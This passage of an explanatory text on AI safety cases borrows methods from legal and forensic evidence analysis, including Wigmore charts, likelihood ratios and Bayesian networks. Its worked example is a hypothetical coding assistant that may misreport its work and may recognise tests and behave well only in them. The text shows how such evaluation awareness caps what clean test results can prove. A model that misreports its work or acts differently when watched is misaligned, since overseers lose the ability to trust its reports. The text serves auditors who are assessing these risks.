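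*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how BlackBerry QNX keeps two versions of the same argument. One is in Goal Structuring Notation, for external auditors, who expect that format. The other is a Bayesian network, meant to convince the company's own safety engineers, who can use it to express doubt and give some parts of the argument more weight than others. An auditor in that position would benefit from asking for both versions.

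### The knife in the Kercher case

Scholars have tried several kinds of diagram on the evidence from the murder of Meredith Kercher, a British student, in Perugia in 2007. An Italian court convicted her flatmate Amanda Knox and Knox's boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito in 2009. Italy's supreme court cleared them in 2015, after several further rulings.

In *A comparison of graphical methods* (2024), Dawid, Dotto and colleagues split into three teams. Joseph Kadane and Maxine Graves drew a Wigmore chart, another team built a Bayesian network, and a third drew a chain event graph, which shows the possible sequences of events as branching paths. All three teams used the same list of 49 items from the first court's written judgment, about a kitchen knife that the police had found in Sollecito's drawer. They left out the DNA evidence on the knife, which experts in a later appeal had considered unreliable.

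Kadane and Graves wanted to chart the claim that this knife was used to kill Kercher, but nothing on the list was directly about that. Much of the evidence was about size. The blade was 17.5 cm long and 3 cm wide. The fatal wound was 8 cm deep and 8 cm long, and a smaller wound was only 1.5 cm long. Measurements like these can show that a knife of a certain size could have made a wound, but many knives are that size. So they charted the weaker claim that the knife was consistent with the wounds. Experts from both sides had testified that the knife was too wide for the smaller wound, which counted against even this claim.

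Twenty of the 49 items were irrelevant to the narrower claim. Some concerned Knox's use of the knife for cooking. Others concerned a police inspector who lied to Knox in jail, telling her there was blood on the knife. Knox told her mother that this worried her, and the court took her worry as evidence that the knife might have been the murder weapon. But an innocent person would surely have worried too, so the episode has no place on the chart.

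But relevance depends on the claim. Evidence of who had used the knife has no bearing on whether the blade fits the wounds, but it might matter a great deal to whether Knox was involved. The same is likely to be true in safety cases. A developer might have pages of results on how well the assistant writes code, but few of those results would be relevant to the claim that it reports honestly.

Kadane and Graves also had to add a proposition that the judgment left out, that the fatal knife was smaller than Sollecito's. A defence expert had testified that the knife entered the larger wound at least two or three times, but the list did not explain why this mattered. Presumably the expert meant that several thrusts with a small knife could leave a long wound.

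Most of the other items were bare conclusions, such as one expert's opinion that the knife was compatible with the wound and another's that it was not. Kadane and Graves found little in these to chart. The teams also had no trial transcript, so they could not see the lawyers' summaries of their reasoning. An auditor who receives a grader's verdicts without the reasons has much the same problem.

The teams drew different links. One expert could not say whether one person or several had committed the crime. Kadane and Graves treated this as irrelevant, while the Bayesian network team linked it to whether the killer used a single knife. The network and the event graph also allowed for the stronger claim that Sollecito's knife was the weapon. Dawid and colleagues conclude that someone else would probably draw a different diagram, much as Roberts and Aitken do about charts.

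The study did not test whether two auditors would reach similar answers, though the teams' disagreement is worrying for anyone who hopes they would. The teams used different methods, and the charting team had changed the claim, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from individual judgment. Having two teams chart the same claim by the same method would have been more informative.

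### Sacco and Vanzetti

Kadane had earlier worked with David Schum on a much larger body of evidence, from the case against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two Italian anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for a robbery and two murders. According to Dawid and colleagues, Kadane and Schum put the claims to be proved at the top of the page, with supporting arguments along vertical lines and contrary arguments and evidence along horizontal ones. They charted both the evidence the jury had heard and evidence that emerged later, and used the charts to bring out unspoken assumptions.

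They then went further than most users of the method by giving odds for the strength of the evidence. A historian of the case separately gave his own odds. In 2024, Kadane and his co-authors charted the Kercher evidence without numbers. They wrote that odds "may not be a natural tool" to use with Wigmore charts and that how to combine the two was still an open question.

### Experiments on argument mapping

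Neither of these studies shows that people who draw charts reason better than people who don't. Most of the experimental evidence comes from students learning a simpler, related method, usually called argument mapping. They put each claim in a box and connect it to the reasons for it and the objections to it. Researchers generally report the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread.

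Van Gelder's *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006) reports large gains in critical thinking at the University of Melbourne, about 0.8 standard deviations semester after semester, with a method he had helped to develop. A 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, summarised in Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), found an average effect of 0.30 for teaching critical thinking by any method, across 128 results from randomised experiments. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a gain over a semester includes whatever the students would have learned anyway.

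A Princeton study did have a comparison group. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) followed 105 first-year students who took a 12-week seminar in mapping arguments from philosophy papers, and 56 who did not. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also scored essays from 15 seminar students and 44 students in a lecture course. The seminar students' essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (0.26 to 1.48).

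Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the groups at random. The comparison group started about 1.5 questions ahead, and students with lower starting scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the seminar's advantage to 1.5 questions, which is still respectable. A more serious problem is that the seminar students also spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of this teaching.

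They also criticise earlier work, much of which had no comparison group and relied on a single test of critical thinking. In some recent studies where students took both that test and the LSAT questions, the effects were a third as large on the LSAT questions.

A controlled trial with 81 psychology students comes closer to isolating the effect of the diagrams. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* compared eight weeks of training in mapping with training in writing hierarchical outlines and with no training. Compared with the untrained group, the mapping group did better on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group did better on analysis and inductive reasoning. A hierarchical outline is similar to a key list, so much of the benefit may come from sorting propositions into order, whether or not arrows connect them.

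*The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* finds the largest improvements in critical thinking mainly in courses that use argument-mapping software. But it also cites two meta-analyses, according to which the best method may be for a specially trained instructor to teach critical thinking within an ordinary subject. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, of which 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. It describes robust evidence as still scarce.

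People who review safety cases are a different population, and nobody seems to have shown in a controlled study that diagrams help them find faults. The nearest evidence comes from Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, who study how well people understand security risk assessments and report that master's students did better with tables than with diagrams made of icons. The same might be true of safety case reviewers, so it makes sense to give them the key list as a table alongside the chart. This adds no work, since the author has to write the list anyway.

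### How much to chart

Most law graduates can learn the basics of charting in ten or twelve hours of teaching, but Roberts and Aitken concede that charting an entire legal case could take days or weeks. By their estimate, an analyst can make useful progress with 20 or 30 propositions but needs 250 to 300 for a reasonably full analysis of a decided case. A patient analyst could pass a thousand on a famous case with masses of evidence. This may help to explain why so few practising lawyers have taken up the method. The chart for the coding assistant already has fifteen propositions, and two of its three main branches are still empty.

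The remedy is to chart selectively. Roberts and Aitken suggest a master chart for the top few levels of the argument, with separate sub-charts for the steps in dispute. For the assistant, the most urgent sub-chart would cover whether the tests resemble real use, because most of the evidence depends on it. Roberts and Aitken also quote a legal scholar's warning that endless redrawing "can become a form of compulsive behaviour", so whoever draws the chart has to know when to stop.

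Redrawing the chart will not show how strong each step is. Roberts and Aitken recommend leaving judgements of strength off the chart, partly because an impression can look like a settled fact once someone has drawn it. On the assistant's chart, the 600 tests in suite A and the 300 transcripts take up one line each, so an assessor cannot tell from the drawing which should count for more.

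## Weighing a single item of evidence

To decide how much the clean result from suite A should count, an assessor has to ask whether it bears on the claim (relevance), whether things happened as reported (credibility), and how strongly it favours the claim over a rival claim (probative force).

The relevance, credibility and force of a single item can differ widely. A careful study of how fast the assistant writes code is credible but irrelevant to whether the assistant is honest. An anonymous message alleging that the assistant faked a test log last week is relevant and would have great force if true, but nobody knows whether to believe it. The result from suite A is relevant, and it is credible if the graders are competent. Its force is harder to judge, and most people would probably overestimate it.

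### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

The rule for updating odds is short:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds are the odds on the claim after the assessor has taken the evidence into account. Suppose she first thinks the rival is four times as probable as the claim, so her prior odds are 1 to 4. She then gets evidence that is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as if the rival is true. Her posterior odds are 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1 in favour of the claim.

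A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 supports the rival, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant to the choice between them. The ratio also accounts for credibility, as long as the assessor describes her evidence accurately. Her evidence from suite A is that the graders flagged nothing, and the probability of that under the rival depends partly on how often graders miss a misreport.

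Odds of 5 to 1 equal a probability of 83% only if there is no third possibility. *Over voor juristen (on)begrijpelijke rapportages door deskundigen* (Mackor and Prakken, 2026) gives the example of a body at the foot of a staircase. Murder may be more probable than a heart attack, but that doesn't make murder probable, because an accident may be more probable than either. The claim about the coding assistant and the rival claim also don't cover every possible rate, so it is safer to report the result as odds.

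### Suite A in numbers

If the claim is true, the assistant has a 0.999 chance of reporting honestly in any one test. If the rival is true, the chance is 0.99. Assume for now that the graders miss nothing and that the model never recognises a test. The likelihood ratio for 600 honest reports in a row is then:

0.999⁶⁰⁰ / 0.99⁶⁰⁰ = 0.549 / 0.0024 ≈ 228

This would be strong evidence. An assessor who began at even odds would end at 228 to 1.

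But the example includes a 20% chance that the model recognises tests, in which case the suite is certain to come out clean. In the other 80% of cases, the earlier figures apply:

- **If the claim is true:** 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.549 = 0.639
- **If the rival is true:** 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0024 = 0.202

The ratio is now 0.639 / 0.202, or about 3.2. Almost all of the 0.202 comes from the chance of recognition, which more tests do not reduce.

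The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let *t* be the chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Let *a* and *b* be the chances of a clean result under the claim and under the rival if it does not. Then:

likelihood ratio = [*t* + (1 − *t*)*a*] / [*t* + (1 − *t*)*b*]

The numerator is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the denominator cannot be less than *t*. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/*t*, however many tests the developer runs.

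| Chance of recognition (*t*) | Ratio for suite A | Limit (1/*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | none |
| 1% | 45 | 100 |
| 5% | 11 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |

Even a 1% chance that the model recognizes it is being tested reduces the test suite's evidential force by four-fifths, so evidence on evaluation awareness matters a great deal to a safety case.

Running more tests can even make things worse. With *t* at 20%, the ratio peaks at about 3.4 after roughly 400 clean tests and then declines. After 6,000 clean tests it would be about 1.01, which is next to worthless. An assistant that misreports in 1 task in 1,000 ought to produce about six misreports in 6,000 tests. If it produces none, the best explanation is that it recognises tests, and that explanation works equally well for the claim and the rival. (If the claim were that the assistant never misreports,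 the ratio would climb towards 5 and stay there.)

The algebra applies to anything that would produce a clean result whatever the truth, not only recognition. For example, a bug might silently discard failed runs, or a grader might be unable to detect a certain kind of misreport. An assessor should count the chance of any such fault towards *t*.

### The same limit in DNA evidence

Forensic scientists face this limit when they report a DNA match. If a profile occurs in one person in a billion, a match seems to deserve a ratio of a billion. But a laboratory can also report a match because somebody swapped two samples or misread a result. Let *r* be the chance that an unconnected person has the same profile, and *f* the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the ratio is:

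1 / [*r* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is one in a billion and *f* is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is just under 1,000, and an even rarer profile would not noticeably change it. If the police found the suspect by searching a large database, and the prior odds against him were 1,000 to 1, the match would only bring the odds to about even.

Such an error led a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, to convict Timothy Durham of rape in 1993, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. Repeating the original test might have repeated the mistake, just as rerunning suite A would not reveal that a model recognises the suite.

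Laboratories can estimate *f* by giving their analysts samples from known sources, but in the United States around the turn of the century, the analysts typically knew they were being tested. Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty when a model recognises that it is being tested.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Decision-makers want to know how probable each hypothesis is given the evidence. It is easy to mistake the first probability for the second, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (Mackor, 2025) gives the example that a cow very probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a cow.

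The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the other evidence made the blood 1% likely to be his before the match, the match raises that probability to about 17%. The 5% figure alone does not show that the blood is 95% likely to be his, because the answer also depends on the other evidence.

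In a safety case, the prosecutor's fallacy is to argue that because a dangerous model would rarely pass, a model that passes is rarely dangerous. For example, an assistant of the rival kind that could not recognise tests would pass suite A only 0.24% of the time. A developer might wrongly conclude that an assistant that passes is 99.76% certain to be better than the rival kind.

A hypothetical group of 10,100 assistants, none of which can recognise a test, illustrates the mistake. A hundred of them misreport in 1 task in 1,000, and the other 10,000 in 1 task in 100. About 55 of the hundred and about 24 of the 10,000 will pass suite A, so 30% of the 79 that pass are of the worse kind. The example is extreme, since few developers would start from odds of 100 to 1 against their own product. But somebody has to state the starting odds, and a developer who commits the fallacy avoids doing so.

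Critics of a safety case can make the opposite mistake, which the Encyclopedia calls the defense attorney's fallacy. In a town of 10,000 people, about 500 would match the blood by chance. The match therefore raises the probability that the blood is the defendant's from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500, but the defence argues that it is worthless because so many other people match. Similarly, a critic might dismiss suite A because a model that recognises tests would have passed anyway. That objection justifies cutting the ratio from 228 to 3.2, but a ratio of 3.2 still favours the claim.

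### How the Netherlands Forensic Institute reports

The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), a government laboratory, has reported likelihood ratios since about 2005. Where it lacks the data for a number, it uses words. The NFI's *Vakbijlage Interdisciplinair Forensisch Onderzoek* (2026), a guide for readers of its reports on cases that involve several kinds of forensic evidence, gives this scale:

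| The findings are ... if the first hypothesis is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| about equally likely | 1 to 2 |
| slightly more likely | 2 to 10 |
| more likely | 10 to 100 |
| much more likely | 100 to 10,000 |
| very much more likely | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| extremely more likely | over 1,000,000 |

In Mackor's shoe print example, the examiner writes that the results are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the print than if another shoe with a similar profile and size did. The examiner states the alternative explanation and describes the results rather than the suspect. On the examiner's scale, suite A's results would be "much more likely" under the claim than under the alternative if the model could not recognise tests. With the 20% chance of recognition, they are only "slightly more likely", which is two categories lower.

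Lawyers usually want to know how probable it is that the suspect did it. Charles Berger, a principal scientist at the institute, has had to disappoint many of them, according to the University of Twente's *Interview with Didier Meuwly*. He would need prior odds to answer, and the institute normally declines to state any because they depend on the rest of the case, such as witness statements and phone taps. The court, not the laboratory, has all of this material.

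The refusal has exceptions. An expert may state prior odds if she is the person best placed to judge them. The NFI's *Vakbijlage DNA-verwantschapsonderzoek* (2026) states that, in work on family relationships, the institute will calculate a posterior probability if explicitly asked, and will state the prior it assumed. It always does so for the Dutch immigration service, using an agreed prior of 50% for each hypothesis. The NFI admits that the 50% is arbitrary but says it hardly ever matters, because the DNA evidence in these cases is nearly always very strong. A safety case cannot use that justification for a likelihood ratio of 3.2. If the claim and the rival were the only possibilities, a prior of 50% would give a posterior of 76%, but a prior of 10% would give only 26%.

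Mackor and Prakken criticise the institute's policy of giving judges only a likelihood ratio. Judges ask for the probability that something happened, and they mistake the ratio for that probability. Some judges have complained that they have to make up the prior odds. A ratio on its own can also mislead badly, because it depends on which rival hypothesis the expert chose.

They illustrate this with the Sally Clark case, using other experts' estimate that a family like hers had a 1 in 850,000 chance of two cot deaths. If the alternative to murder is "she did not kill them", and cot death is the only other explanation, the two deaths have a likelihood ratio of 850,000 in favour of murder. If the alternative is "both died of cot death", the ratio is 1, because both babies are dead under either hypothesis. The prior odds of murder are about 1 to 1.7 million in the first version, because double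 murder is even rarer than double cot death, and 1 to 2 in the second. Both versions give posterior odds of 1 to 2, so she was more probably innocent, but a jury that heard only the ratio of 850,000 would almost certainly have convicted her.

Mackor and Prakken think experts should sometimes supply prior odds when good statistics exist. This seems right for safety cases too, since a developer may know how often earlier versions of its assistant misreported. Unlike a laboratory report, a safety case also has to reach a conclusion. It is sensible for the test report to give the likelihood ratio and for the safety case to state the prior odds separately, with reasons, so that an auditor who disagrees can substitute her own.

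Before an examination, NFI experts also often list the possible results, how probable each one is and how strong the evidence from each would be. This practice is worth copying in safety cases. For suite A, it would have shown that, oddly, with the 20% chance of recognition, a single misreport in 600 tests produces a ratio of about 23, far better for the developer than the 3.2 from no misreports. The misreport itself counts against the assistant. But in the example a model that recognises tests never misreports in them, so one misreport would rule out recognition and make the 599 honest reports strong evidence again. Two misreports would bring the ratio down to about 2.2, and three would favour the rival. A misreport from a real assistant would not rule out recognition, because real models sometimes misbehave even in tests they recognise.

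### Confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0

Safety engineers have their own ways of measuring what evidence contributes. The best developed are in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases by Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to part of the template for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

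The method starts from a sound observation. An assessor may be confident in a claim after seeing the evidence only because she was confident beforehand, so her final confidence is a poor guide to what the evidence added. A confirmation measure isolates the change. Two of the measures that Barrett and colleagues describe compare the probability of the claim before the evidence, P(C), with its probability afterwards, P(C|E):

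- **Keynes:** log [P(C|E) / P(C)]
- **Eells:** P(C|E) − P(C)

An older measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a claim and its negation. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) traces it to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. One of the measures engineers use is therefore in effect the same as the one forensic scientists use.

We assume, for this comparison only, that the claim about the coding assistant and the rival claim are the only two possibilities. Three assessors have different priors but all accept the ratio of 3.2 for suite A.

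| Prior | Posterior | Keynes (base 10) | Eells | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.42 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 3.2 |

All three assessors agree about the tests, yet their Keynes and Eells scores differ widely. The sceptic at 10% learned most by Keynes's measure, while the undecided assessor at 50% learned most by Eells's. If a developer reports either score alone, an auditor cannot tell how much of it comes from the tests and how much from the developer's prior. A likelihood ratio is a better choice for a document that outsiders will check, because the auditor can combine it with whatever prior she likes.

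Bloomfield and Rushby also use the measures to decide when the evidence for a claim is weighty enough for the author to treat the claim as true and continue the logical argument. Barrett and colleagues note that the method includes no threshold for "weighty enough" and no procedure for obtaining the probabilities, presumably because both depend on the system. A threshold also discards information. If a ratio of 3 were enough, suite A would pass with 3.2 or with 228, and a reader of the higher-level argument couldn't tell which.

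*Assurance 2.0* mostly advises against calculating numbers and prefers judgements of low, medium or high. It also uses the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, which is the likelihood ratio minus one, divided by the likelihood ratio plus one. This is zero when the evidence favours neither side. *Assurance 2.0* concludes that test results score zero if the assessor knows nothing about the requirements or about the "oracle", meaning whatever decides if a test came out right. For suite A the oracle is the graders, so 600 clean tests give no support to the safety claim for an auditor who knows nothing about them.

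### What a test report has to contain

A reader can form a likelihood ratio only if the report gives enough detail to estimate how probable the result was under a rival hypothesis. Many of these details are easy to leave out, and each can change the ratio greatly. The calculations below set aside the chance of recognition, so they start from a ratio of 228.

The report should state which rival hypothesis it assumes, because "strong evidence of honesty" could describe very different likelihood ratios. For the same 600 clean tests, the ratio is about 4 if the rival hypothesis is that the model misreports in 1 task in 300, 228 if it is 1 in 100, and about 13 trillion if it is 1 in 20.

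It should also give the graders' error rate and explain how the developer measured it. If the graders miss half of all misreports at random, the ratio falls from 228 to about 15. If they would miss every misreport of the relevant kind, the ratio falls to 1.

To judge a claim that a model cannot do something, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability, including the prompts and tools they used, the number of attempts they allowed, and any extra training. Suppose a capable model would have a 50% chance of failing under the testers' methods. Failure is then at most twice as likely for a model that lacks the ability as for one that has it, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is at most 2. Better methods that cut this chance to 10% would raise the limit to 10.

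Barrett and colleagues list this problem among their "defeaters", specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if they were correct. They had fifty copies of a small OpenAI model act as experts and estimate how likely each doubt was to be correct. The panel's estimates were 62% for limited visibility of how far developers had enhanced a model and 66% for evaluators biasing their choice of tasks under pressure. These percentages are hard to interpret because the safety case is a template and describes no actual system, but the doubts apply to almost any test report.

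Finally, the report should list the tests that the developer ran but did not publish. Suppose it ran ten suites like suite A and published one that came out clean. An assistant of the rival kind has a 0.24% chance of passing a given suite, but about a 2.4% chance of passing at least one of ten. An assistant that fits the claim is almost certain to pass at least one. A reader who learns only that at least one of the ten was clean should therefore use a ratio of about 42 instead of 228. With a hundred suites, the ratio would be less than 5. The published result looks the same in each case, so the reader cannot make this correction unless the developer discloses how many suites it ran.

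## Building a Bayesian network

The assessor of the coding assistant has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 for suite A and 300 transcripts from real use in which a reviewer found no misreports. She can combine the two in a Bayesian network. This example is small enough to work through by hand, which shows the arithmetic that the software for larger networks does not show.

### Variables, tables and the product formula

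Each variable in a network has a fixed list of states, exactly one of which is true. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second variable's states depend on the state of the first. Statisticians call the first variable a parent and the second its child. The arrows must not form a loop.

The invented example needs four variables, each with two states:

| Variable | States | Parents |
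|---|---|---|
| Misreporting rate | 1 in 1,000 (the claim) or 1 in 100 (the rival) | None |
| Evaluation awareness | Present or absent | None |
| Suite A | Clean or not | Misreporting rate, evaluation awareness |
| Transcripts | Clean or not | Misreporting rate |

Every variable has a probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' states. The misreporting rate and evaluation awareness have no parents, so one number is enough for each. Here the assessor starts with even odds on the claim and a 20% chance of evaluation awareness. Suite A has two parents and so needs four rows:

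| Misreporting rate | Evaluation awareness | Chance that suite A is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Present | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Absent | 0.549 |
| 1 in 100 | Present | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | Absent | 0.0024 |

The reviewer catches half of all misreports, so she would flag 1 transcript in 2,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 200 if the rival is true. The chances that she flags none of the 300 are:

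- **If the claim is true:** 0.9995³⁰⁰ = 0.861
- **If the rival is true:** 0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.222

To find the probability of any complete combination of states, the assessor multiplies one entry from each table. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(rate, awareness, suite A, transcripts) = P(rate) × P(awareness) × P(suite A | rate, awareness) × P(transcripts | rate)

For example, multiplying 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.549 × 0.861 gives a probability of 0.189 that the claim is true, the model lacks evaluation awareness, and both suite A and the transcripts come out clean. Every Bayesian network has a formula of this kind, with one factor for the probability of each variable given its parents.

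When the evidence arrives, the assessor discards the combinations that conflict with it and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Both results were clean, which leaves four combinations:

| Misreporting rate | Evaluation awareness | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Absent | 0.189 | 63.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Present | 0.086 | 28.9% |
| 1 in 100 | Present | 0.022 | 7.5% |
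| 1 in 100 | Absent | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

The claim is true in the top two rows, so its probability is now about 92%. The likelihood ratios give the same result. The transcripts have a ratio of 0.861 / 0.222, or about 3.9, and multiplying this by the ratio for suite A gives about 12.3. A sceptic who started at 10% would end at about 58%.

So 300 transcripts from real use are stronger evidence than 600 tests, even though the reviewer misses half of what she is looking for. Another 300 clean transcripts would raise their ratio from 3.9 to about 15, but another 600 clean tests would lower the ratio for suite A to 2.2, because such a long clean run would be evidence that the model recognises tests. A developer that can afford one more round of checking should therefore spend the money on transcripts, provided they are typical of the work the assistant will do.

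Real networks are too large for this. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, note that nobody had efficient algorithms for the calculation until the late 1980s. An investigator can now enter her findings and read off the result. *A Bayesian decision approach to classify crime scene observations in sharp-force fatalities* gives an example from a network for telling suicide from homicide. The body was at home, the weapon lay some distance away, there were no sharp-force injuries to the back, and the victim had no psychiatric history. With these findings entered, the probability of homicide is 88%.

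### Why the arrows point away from the claim

On the assistant's argument chart, support runs upwards from the evidence to the claim. In the network, the arrows run from the misreporting rate to the test results, because the rate helps cause them.

Prakken (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, explains the difference with smoke and fire. Someone reasoning with a chart sees smoke, applies the generalisation "smoke means fire" and concludes that there is presumably a fire. Someone using a network starts from the fact that fire causes smoke, and must then consider what else could have caused the smoke, such as a smoke machine, and how probable each cause was to begin with. Prakken suggests that the generalisation is a summary of that longer calculation.

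The two approaches can give very different answers when nobody has evidence for an alternative cause. In Prakken's approach, an alternative is an exception to the generalisation and counts only if there is evidence for it. He sees this as a defence against conspiracy theories. In a network, the alternative has a probability from the start. An assessor who ignored evaluation awareness until somebody proved that this model had it would give suite A a ratio of 228 instead of 3.2. That would be a mistake with recent models, because many of them recognise tests.

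Some arrows do point towards the claim. A motive helps cause a murder, so it is a parent of guilt. Similarly, if the developer had trained the assistant to admit its failures, that training would be a parent of the misreporting rate.

An arrow doesn't have to represent a cause. Height and weight are related, for example, and an analyst can draw the arrow between them in whichever direction makes the table easier to fill in. Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, warns that readers may mistake a network's arrows for causes, so it helps to write a sentence beside each arrow explaining what it means.

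### What a missing arrow means

Each arrow left out of a network is an assumption. Here, there is no arrow between evaluation awareness and the misreporting rate, which means that learning about one, before seeing any results, is assumed not to change the probabilities assigned to the other.

Dawid and colleagues describe a way to find such assumptions without any arithmetic. To check whether two variables are independent once certain others are known:

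1. Delete everything except the two variables, the known ones and all their ancestors.
2. Join any two parents that share a child, then remove the arrowheads.
3. Look for a path between the two variables that avoids the known ones. If there is none, they are independent.

Every path between suite A and the transcripts goes through the misreporting rate, so the two are independent once the rate is known. This is why the assessor could multiply 3.2 by 3.9. She could not do the same with suites A and B, because evaluation awareness would affect both.

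The misreporting rate and evaluation awareness, however, are no longer independent once the assessor knows the result of suite A, because they share suite A as a child and the second step therefore joins them. The clean result from suite A raises the probability of evaluation awareness from 20% to 48%, since awareness is one possible explanation for it. The clean transcripts then lower it to 36%, although they have nothing to do with tests, because they make it more likely that the assistant really is honest, and an honest assistant doesn't need to recognise tests to pass them. A likelihood ratio for the claim alone would not show these changes in the probability of evaluation awareness.

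The assumption that awareness and the misreporting rate start out independent is doubtful, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched is probably more likely to misreport in real use. Suppose the chance of awareness were 10% under the claim and 30% under the rival, which is still 20% overall. The combined ratio would fall from 12.3 to 7.6, and the final probability of the claim would be 88%. An auditor should therefore check the missing arrows as closely as the drawn ones.

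### Choosing variables, states, arrows and numbers

An author has to decide how much one variable should cover. Fenton and three colleagues built a network for the Simonshaven case, in which Dutch courts convicted a man of killing his wife on a walk. They left out the evidence they thought proved least, partly to keep the network readable. They later regretted combining some ideas in a single variable. Their variable for the husband's "capability" covered both whether he was strong enough to kill her and whether he was mentally capable of it. "Credible" meant both that a witness was honest and that he remembered correctly, but an honest witness may have been too far away to see. A variable called "honest" could cause the same trouble in a safety case if it didn't distinguish deliberate false reports from careless ones.

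The states must cover every possibility, and the choice of states can affect the result more than any single number. The 92% for the coding assistant is based on the assumption that its misreporting rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If the author adds 1 in 300 as a third state and gives all three equal prior probabilities, the probability of the claim drops to 70%, and the new state gets 24%. The ratio between the probabilities of the original two rates stays at 12.3. An author who wants to quote a percentage should include enough rates that adding another barely changes it.

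More arrows make a network more realistic but also harder to fill in. A variable with *k* two-valued parents needs 2ᵏ rows in its probability table, so three parents need 8 rows and ten need 1,024. If each parent has three states, ten parents need 59,049. Nobody can give considered judgements for so many rows. One remedy is to group the parents under summary variables. Six two-valued parents need 64 rows, but if they fall into two groups of three, the two summaries need 8 rows each and the child needs only 4. This assumes that each group affects the child only through its summary.

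Someone then has to supply the numbers. In the example, the entries for suite A follow from the claim and the rival, and planting misreports could establish how often the reviewer catches them. The 20% for evaluation awareness and the prior odds are judgements. An auditor can replace a number more easily if the author has marked it as a measurement, a calculation or a named person's judgement.

Probabilities that look sensible one at a time can have odd consequences together, as van Leeuwen and Hampson point out for criminal cases in *Casing the Joint*. The safety case's author can test for this by checking what the network predicts before entering any evidence. For example, the coding assistant's network implies only a 42% chance that suite A comes out clean. If a single misreport would have astonished the developer, then the developer doesn't really believe one of the tables, most likely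 the one with even prior odds.

### Legal idioms and templates

Critics complain that every analyst invents a network from scratch. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) offers a more systematic method, in which the analyst builds a network by joining together a small set of recurring patterns called idioms.

The most common idiom is evidence-accuracy, in which a report has two parents, the fact reported and the accuracy of the source. In the Simonshaven network, the husband says that he was walking with his wife. If he is credible, he is 99 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. If he is not credible, the likelihood ratio is 1, and his statement is not evidence either way. If a witness like this has a 90% chance of being credible, and is otherwise as likely to say one thing as the other,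 the likelihood ratio for his statement is only about 16.

This idiom can also expose a mistake about the transcripts. "The reviewer catches half of all misreports" could mean that she has an even chance of noticing each one. It could also mean that she either knows what to look for and catches them all or doesn't and catches none, with a 50% chance of each. She catches half on average either way, but on the second reading the ratio for 300 clean transcripts falls from 3.9 to about 1.7. The example assumes an even chance for each misreport, but a real author who was unsure would need a separate variable for the reviewer's accuracy.

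In the cause-consequence idiom, one event leads to another. For example, the husband owned a gun, used it in the killing, and threw it away at a pump station. Each event has its own evidence, and the accuracy of that evidence is uncertain. Another idiom makes motive and opportunity parents of guilt. Since the husband was undoubtedly at the scene, Fenton and his colleagues replaced opportunity with the number of other people in the wood.

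Rival accounts are harder to model. The network has one variable for "the husband killed her" and another for "a man in the bushes killed her". Exactly one of them should be true, but the tables don't guarantee this, so the team added a constraint variable to enforce it. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, objects that this solution is incorrect and reports that the team knew this but thought the error insignificant. A single variable with two states would have been simpler, but the team told him that its tables would have been too large. A safety case should use a single variable where it can, as the coding assistant's network does for its misreporting rate.

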